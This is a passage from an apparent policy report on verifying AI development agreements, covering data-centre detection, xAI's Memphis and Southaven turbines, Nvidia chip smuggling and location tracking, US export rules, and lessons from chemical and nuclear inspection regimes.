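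Finding a data centre in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in an image. Epoch AI warns that it may overlook many sites below 100 MW, ten times the threshold, because nobody has reported on them. Some large sites lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of its own AI chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside. These thresholds also apply only to sites that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

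Satellites miss small sites, and how much this matters depends on what a restriction forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or regulating AI development, one of which would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, an H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the number format that most frontier training runs use. If chips achieve 40% of that rate, 1,000 of them would reach the 10^25 limit in about five months. The strictest proposal sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips could reach in about two weeks. It would also monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

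### What electricity companies could add

A utility knows how much power each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, but a data centre's use is high and nearly constant. Utility records could therefore expose a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above. Grid operators may know of large sites even earlier. Epoch AI used a 2024 list of new electricity loads from MISO, an American grid operator, and many of the loads were data centres.

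Constant demand doesn't prove that a customer runs AI chips. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 such mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check one by one. The estimate for those above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other American businesses are large enough to use that much power.

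Electricity records work best together with satellite images, because each method can detect things the other can't. A building with no visible industrial purpose that draws 10 MW would be worth visiting. But a foreign monitor would need the utility's cooperation, which a state suspected of a violation could forbid. The records also leave out electricity that a data centre generates for itself, as xAI's data centres in Memphis do.

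### The xAI turbines

In June 2024 xAI announced a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, later called Colossus 1. Residents soon noticed gas turbines there. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, recounts the dispute from the opponents' side. In August 2024 the Center asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits, and the department found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

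The Southern Environmental Law Center photographed xAI's Memphis site from the air in April 2025 and counted 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, who had been in contact with the company, accepted the count but said 20 of the turbines were in storage. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," he said, according to e-mc2.gr's *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*. The Center then flew over again with a thermal camera and found 33 turbines giving off significant heat, according to its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*, so at least 18 of the 20 supposedly in storage were hot. Thermal images record only one moment and cannot measure emissions, but these were good evidence against the mayor's claim.

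Photographs could not show whether the turbines needed permits, and the health department decided that temporary ones did not. In June 2025 the Center gave notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, xAI removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15. The Center's timeline places the removal after the notice, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit helped. But xAI had applied to keep only 15, so it may have planned to remove the rest anyway.

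A similar dispute began over Colossus 2, which gets power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits because they were temporary and stood on trailers. In November, neighbours began to complain about the noise. In January 2026, the EPA stated that even portable turbines require permits. Nearly two weeks later, a thermal drone filmed the turbines running, according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* reports that the EPA had still taken no action by April.

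xAI had acknowledged running 27 unpermitted turbines in Southaven as of January, but in July Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported 59. The figure came from emails between the regulator and the company's consultants, which reporters obtained through a public records request. Two of the 59 were at a separate site that the reporters could not locate. By October the number had reached 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), and the regulator had allowed some to run five months longer than the usual 12.

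The NAACP sued in April 2026. The US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, partly on national security grounds, but Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected the company's argument that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). She has not yet decided whether the company is liable, and had not decided at the time of that ruling whether it must switch the turbines off. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026). The company says it will remove the temporary turbines by July 2027 (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, 2026). By then some may have been there for nearly two years.

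Mississippi's regulator says that the turbines comply with state rules and that the judge's order does not bind it. It acted much faster when it agreed that the company had broken a rule. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the regulator learned at a July 2026 meeting that the company had begun building without water permits. Staff visited the next day, and within four weeks the regulator had sent two notices of violation, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day. Outsiders had documented the turbines in far more detail, but the authorities with the power to act disagreed about the law.

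### What outside evidence can't establish

Outside observers can tell that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, but not what it computes. The cooling fans run whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, and the network traffic that would reveal a large training run stays inside the building. Epoch AI often can't even tell which company is using a site, because AI developers rent chips under secret agreements.

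A site's size limits how much computation it could have done. If the estimate for Horinger is right, its chips running at their maximum rate could have performed about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. An outsider could therefore rule out a larger run there in that time, but could not show that a smaller one took place. That would require access to the chips or their records, as a later section explains. Outside evidence is more decisive where an agreement requires states to declare all large data centres, because an undeclared one would then be a violation whatever it computed.

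Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centres. They note that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so several data centres of about 5,000 chips might together do the work of a large one. Each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. But a few companies handle all the chips before they reach any data centre.

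## Suppliers, shippers and cloud providers as monitors

A company that sells restricted goods knows what it sold, to whom and when, often before the buyer has broken any rule. Chemical regulators have relied on that knowledge for decades.

### Three ways to watch chemical sales

Drug traffickers need chemicals that also have legal uses. Acetic anhydride is used to make aspirin as well as heroin, and pseudoephedrine is used in cold medicine as well as to make methamphetamine. Under the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking, a country can ask for advance notice of shipments of such chemicals. The exporting company applies to its own government, which tells the importing government who is buying, what, how much, and when the shipment should leave. Since 2006, governments have been able to exchange these notices through PEN Online, a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board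 (INCB), which monitors how countries carry out the UN drug treaties.

Every planned export triggers a notice, whether or not anyone finds it suspicious. The importing government can check whether the buyer exists, holds a licence and plausibly needs that quantity, and it can object before the goods leave. In the first half of 2007, an INCB operation that examined shipments of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine prevented the diversion of more than 50 tonnes, by the INCB's own count. But some importing governments answer late or not at all, and the shipment may then go ahead. Traffickers have adapted by using chemicals the treaty doesn't yet list, or by buying listed ones inside a country, where no export notice is needed.

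The European Union relies on sellers to notice suspicious buyers of chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, restricts sales to the public of concentrated hydrogen peroxide, nitric acid and several other chemicals. Sellers and online marketplaces must report any suspicious purchase or attempted purchase to a national contact point within 24 hours. This duty also covers common products such as acetone. A purchase can be suspicious if, for example, the customer can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to prove their identity, or insists on paying a large sum in cash.

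Individual cases are better evidence of how well this works than the number of reports, because nobody knows how many bomb-makers the sellers missed. In February 2011 an American supplier told the FBI about a student in Texas who had tried to order $435 worth of phenol, and the freight company that was due to receive the package called the police. By the time the FBI arrested him three weeks later, he had already obtained concentrated nitric and sulphuric acid. A court sentenced him to life in prison for attempting to build a bomb.

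A tip is also useless if nobody follows it up. Months before Anders Breivik bombed Oslo in July 2011, Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemicals seller, including Breivik. An official inquiry later criticised the service for leaving the list untouched for so long.

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on two governments' records of the same trade. By the end of March each year, member states declare their previous year's exports and imports of certain listed chemicals, including the quantities and the countries involved. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, compares the exporter's and importer's declarations. If one country declares sending 50 tonnes and the other declares receiving 30, someone has to explain the difference.

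Mismatches usually have a harmless explanation. A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January and appear in different years' figures. One country may count a dilute mixture that the other leaves out, or record the port where the goods changed ships as their destination. The OPCW finds many mismatches every year and asks the governments concerned to explain them, but many remain unresolved. Because so many mismatches are innocent, a new one is weak evidence of diversion. The evidence also comes late, since a shipment in January may not appear in a declaration until almost 15 months afterwards.

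### What each company can see

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Most of these chips are Nvidia's. Server builders such as Gigabyte, Super Micro and Dell install them in servers, which often reach data centres through a distributor. A data centre's owner may use the chips or rent them out over the internet. Companies that specialise in renting out AI chips are called neoclouds.

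Nvidia knows how many chips each server builder bought, and the identity of its recent chips can be verified cryptographically. The server builder records each machine's serial number and first buyer. A distributor sees the order, the payment and the delivery address. Shippers and customs officers see the paperwork and the weight of the crates, usually for one leg of the journey. The data-centre operator can read the serial numbers in its own racks. A neocloud also knows who pays and how many chips each customer uses, but it may not know who ultimately owns the customer.

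Smugglers exploit the gaps between these records. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The quantities range from a handful to 10,000 chips that go straight into a data centre. Everyone who handled the chips earlier took part in what looked like a legal sale, so only someone with information from both ends of the chain can detect the diversion.

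### How diversion to China came to light

In November 2026, journalists at Bloomberg found Chinese documents listing the serial numbers of a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. According to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), a local company had pledged the system as security for a $14 million bank loan. A lender has to be able to identify its collateral, which would explain why the serial numbers were on record.

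Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had matched the numbers to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte did not know how the machine had reached Shanghai and that neither American nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. NewsBricks adds that the buyer's contract prohibited resale. Gigabyte had the sales record but no reason to check it until someone found the machine. The record identified only the first buyer, so nobody has publicly established who moved the machine.

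The Shanghai data centre is reportedly linked to a former chief executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that was once Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the system, as *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* points out. The US government has been investigating Megaspeed separately. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) gives this sequence:

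- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed to check on the chips, and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

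The departments issued the statement in response to press coverage, so it is not a neutral account of who discovered what. It mentions no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. In late November 2026, more than a year after the visit, the US government put Megaspeed and several related companies on a trade blacklist because of the risk of diversion.

Nvidia's "no sell" listing may not have stopped the supply of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed went on receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, directly from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted it to ship to Megaspeed. If both accounts are right, the chips kept arriving even though the supplier and the government each had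 grounds for concern.

Prosecutors made the Super Micro case public in March 2026 with an indictment alleging a scheme to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren then asked the Commerce Department to suspend export licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Nvidia denied knowing of the scheme and said it gives diverted systems no service or support. By November the government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations.

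These cases don't show how much diversion there is, because discovered cases are not a random sample. In its statement, the Justice Department alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. According to Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. Nvidia was counting only what the authorities and journalists had found, so the total is at least that large but otherwise unknown.

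### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Serial numbers identify a diverted chip only after someone finds it. Location verification is meant to show where a chip is while it is running. A server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel there and back. Therefore

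greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 10 ms over a cable, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment at both ends takes time to respond. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip appear farther away, but can't speed up the signal in a cable to make it appear closer. A signal sent through the air could travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious monitor would allow 1,500 km.

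Suppose a company has declared that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur. Shanghai is about 3,750 km away, so a chip there would need at least 37 ms to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur over fibre, or 25 ms through the air. A 10 ms reply would therefore rule out Shanghai. A 10 ms reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is only about 140 km away. The reply would have to arrive within about 1.4 ms over fibre, or less than 1 ms if the owner might have a link through the air.

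Landmarks therefore need to be near the data centres they check. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that 100 to 500 new servers would be enough, at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, less than the loan secured on the single system in Shanghai. The institute estimated that the necessary change to the chips' software would cost less than $1 million.

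A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is where its owner says, if nobody has copied the secret key it signs with. Silence is much harder to interpret, because a chip that doesn't answer may have been smuggled into China and be running there without an internet connection, or it may be broken, in storage or switched off for repairs. If 1% of 100,000 legally held chips are silent on a given day, the monitor has 1,000 false alarms, and somebody has to visit or at least ask for an explanation.

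### Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025, before the tool's release, TRT World described it as optional software that customers install themselves. It estimates a chip's position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia would also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

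Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the estimate Koopmanschap and Barten used, which also includes other makers' chips. The new requirement should raise the share, but it applies only to neoclouds. A shell company that plans to resell its chips has no reason to install the software. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise customers who ignore it.

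Nvidia has some leverage because customers want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped it get approval for sales there (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

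The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department can choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site, declarations by companies and location signals. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that location signals were the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade.

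A declaration by the company that holds the chips adds little, since a smuggler can sign a false one. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. A location signal would avoid that problem, at least for chips that are online. None of these mechanisms would disable a diverted chip. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each chip to verify a licence before going online.

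The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate. There is no public record of how well the tool works against owners who try to defeat it.

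The industry's commercial objection is stronger. Chinese regulators have asked whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies, and other foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that strict 1998 export rules for satellites led foreign manufacturers to build and advertise satellites without American parts. Buyers of AI chips might also turn away from American products. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But American rules had already largely closed China to Nvidia's best chips, so those sales don't show how buyers elsewhere would respond to tracking.

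As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

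### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can rent AI chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. American rules had prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China since 2023, but it was unclear whether this covered renting out computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Buyers moved to a less clearly restricted part of the trade, much as drug traffickers turned to unlisted chemicals.

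The US government closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the chips are for American companies.

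The rule makes the cloud provider a monitor. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter is expected to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Chips already installed can also need a licence if their owner starts renting them to a restricted customer.

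The threshold is roughly the capacity of 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their maximum rate, those chips would take about 13 months to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in the standard 16-bit number format, or just over six months in a faster 8-bit one. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share resources or workloads, but a customer could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. Each provider would see only a modest order, like a shop that sells a bomb-maker one ingredient. Someone would have to compare the providers' records to detect the pattern.

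Nvidia's own limit was much looser. Earlier in November it had told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If business is proportional to the number of chips rented, a site with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers.

### When the monitor profits from the sale

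The supplier of $435 worth of phenol had almost nothing to lose by calling the FBI, but an AI chip supplier that reports a large customer may lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, perhaps to a competitor that screens its customers less carefully.

Nvidia's record shows why its assurances are not enough. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and reportedly told lawmakers that customers "monitor themselves very carefully". UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that in December 2025, six months after the "no sell" listing, Nvidia said an internal review had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed. Nobody has shown that Nvidia knew of any diversion, and the review may be right about Megaspeed. But a seller that finds diversion may have to give up sales, so it has a strong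 incentive not to search its records thoroughly.

Legal liability can change that incentive if the penalty is large and likely enough. But if liability depends on what the seller knew, the seller may avoid asking questions. The November rule partly corrects this by treating a data centre's refusal to answer as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve.

The legal basis for the part on renting is uncertain, though. BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority to regulate this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House has passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, but it has not become law. The defence bill's AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions on remote access. Until Congress enacts such authority, a cloud provider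 facing a penalty can argue that BIS had no power to impose it.

Independent checks avoid the conflict of interest more directly. A US rule of January 2026 on licensed chip sales to China requires an American laboratory to test every shipment before export. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that the laboratory may not have a financial stake in the companies involved. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but not where the chip goes afterwards. An independent body could check location by running the landmark servers, which belong to Nvidia in the case of Fleet Intelligence, so that the signed replies go to someone who doesn't profit from further chip sales.

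Governments could also match records, as the OPCW does for chemicals. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. He has also urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Comparing the two lists would show which chips Malaysian buyers had bought but no data centre had declared. AI chips should be easier to match than chemicals, because each chip can be identified individually and can't be diluted or blended. Matching serial numbers would not detect a data centre that declares chips it has already sold on, so someone would still need to check the racks.

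BIS has too few staff to do much of that, and Transformer describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. BIS also needs the host country's cooperation, which Singapore's police provided for the visit to Megaspeed. Data from suppliers could help BIS choose which sites to visit first, as long as it also picks some at random, since a seller may not report its best customers as suspects.

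## Inspectors with a right of entry

American export officials need another government's permission to look for smuggled chips on its territory. OPCW inspectors already have permission to carry out their inspections in 193 countries, each of which granted it by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA has similar rights at nuclear sites. Both organisations have carried out inspections for decades, and people who want international inspection of AI data centres often cite them as models.

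### How the OPCW inspects a chemical plant

The convention bans chemical weapons but not the chemical industry, which handles many of the same substances. Its lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by risk. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains weapon ingredients with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals are a fourth category, because some could switch to making weapon ingredients.

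The process starts when governments declare, by 31 March, their trade figures and what their plants did in the previous year. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 72 governments met the 2026 deadline, including six that reported having nothing to declare. The year before, 76 declared on time and 25 declared late.

The OPCW then chooses which plants to visit. It visits Schedule 2 plants more often, and picks most of the others with software that selects at random, weighted by location and risk. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year in the two lower-risk categories, however large its chemical industry.

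In 2025 inspectors made 200 visits in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They visited 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 plants, 10 Schedule 3 plants and 130 plants in the fourth category. Roughly 5,000 plants are subject to inspection, more than 4,000 of them in the fourth category. A plant in that category therefore has about a 3% chance of a visit in a given year, and about a 26% chance over ten years.

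The OPCW planned 210 visits for 2026 but warned in March that travel costs and insecurity might prevent some of them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that by October the OPCW was also running out of money because members, above all the United States, had not paid their dues on time.

A government gets 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for plants in lower-risk categories. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also ask for samples, which a plant employee usually takes while they watch. The inspectors analyse each sample on site with a portable instrument that separates the chemicals and breaks them into fragments. Software then compares the pattern of fragment masses with the OPCW's library of relevant chemicals.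 Inspectors can set the software to display only the matches, so they learn whether a banned chemical is present without learning the company's recipe.

When someone may have made or used a chemical weapon, the OPCW splits each sample between at least two outside laboratories. It adds control samples whose contents it knows, and the laboratories can't tell which samples are the controls. The laboratories have to do well in regular tests to keep their OPCW designation. If two of them independently identify the same nerve agent, a mistake at one laboratory can't explain the result. But the process can take months. Inspectors in Syria sampled buried barrels in August 2025, and the OPCW gave the government a summary of the results in January 2026.

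Inspectors hand over their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing a visit. The government can comment before the final report, which is normally confidential, so routine inspections are hard for outsiders to judge. They have not uncovered any publicly known chemical weapons programme, perhaps because they deter companies and governments from misusing declared plants. But a government that wanted chemical weapons would also have good reason to make them at an undeclared site.

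### Challenge inspections and managed access

The convention lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, including undeclared sites. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The suspected state can't refuse an inspection, but it can delay one. It gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. That gives the state up to five days, which is long enough to burn documents, but removing every chemical trace from a production line is much harder.

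Managed access limits what inspectors see. The inspected state may cover equipment, put away sensitive papers, switch off computers, and let inspectors enter only rooms they pick at random. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation. Governments wanted these protections because a rival could otherwise use an inspection to spy on a military base or copy an industrial process.

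No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the convention has been in force since 1997. There are several likely reasons. The accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence to show where to look. If the inspectors found nothing, the suspect could claim it had been cleared. The suspect could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. A private request for clarification carries less risk. After so long without a challenge, the first one would also look like a very hostile act.

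The OPCW's staff can't order one themselves. In March 2026 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Executive Council that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war were of serious concern. But he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work, and his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such a situation.

### What Syria did not declare

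Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, led the United States to threaten air strikes. The Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria declared 26 locations. The inspectors did well with what Syria declared. They verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

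Inspectors soon realised that the declaration was incomplete, partly because their samples contained traces of chemicals that Syria had not admitted making. From 2014 they recorded 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of possible weapons. They did not know where the missing items were, and President Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed them for 11 years.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 locations beyond the declared 26 may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era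 Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs.

Inspectors can arrive too late even when the government cooperates. In August 2025, weapons experts from the Assad era told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new authorities to keep them there and postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

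The inspectors also found evidence that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons, but this did not make his government give up the weapons. In 2017 a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let its own staff identify who had carried out attacks in Syria. Those staff attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind these attacks, but Syria did not comply.

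By April 2021, outsiders had detected Syria's violation and attributed several attacks. That month the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the only penalty they could agree on, but it was too weak to change what Syria did. Only the UN Security Council could have imposed binding international sanctions, and Russia has a veto there. The United States and its allies had bombed Syrian sites in 2017 and 2018 without the Council's approval, but the undeclared weapons remained.

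Syria regained its rights in July 2026, on a proposal that 66 states co-sponsored, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, notes that 19 of the 26 issues were still open ten days earlier. The 2021 decision had required Syria to resolve them all first, but the members relaxed that condition in November 2025. The leniency was reasonable because the new government was helping to find the weapons, but that help was due more to the change of government than to the penalty.

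### Accounting for nuclear material

Inspectors from the IAEA start with quantities. For each part of a nuclear plant, the operator reports how much uranium or plutonium it held at the start of a period, what came in, what went out and what is left. Inspectors check the records and measure some of the material themselves. The amount missing from the books is

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

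If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Small differences are normal because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. The IAEA therefore compares the difference with a "significant quantity", the amount that must not go missing unnoticed. For plutonium this is 8 kg, the same figure the IAEA uses to plan its sampling. For highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

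At a large plant, the measurement error can exceed a significant quantity. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the agency's benchmark. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again.

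Swipe samples can reveal work that is missing from a plant's records. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium and a particle is highly enriched, the operator has to explain it.

A suspicious sample may have an innocent explanation, or at least one different from the obvious one. In 2003, swipe samples from Natanz, an Iranian enrichment site, contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand equipment from abroad. The IAEA compared them with samples from Pakistani centrifuge parts and concluded in 2005 that the results tended to support Iran's account for most of the particles.

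### How undeclared nuclear sites came to light

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium and design a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to let inspectors go anywhere. Intelligence from governments and a defector helped the inspectors decide where to look. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment out of a military base near Fallujah, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

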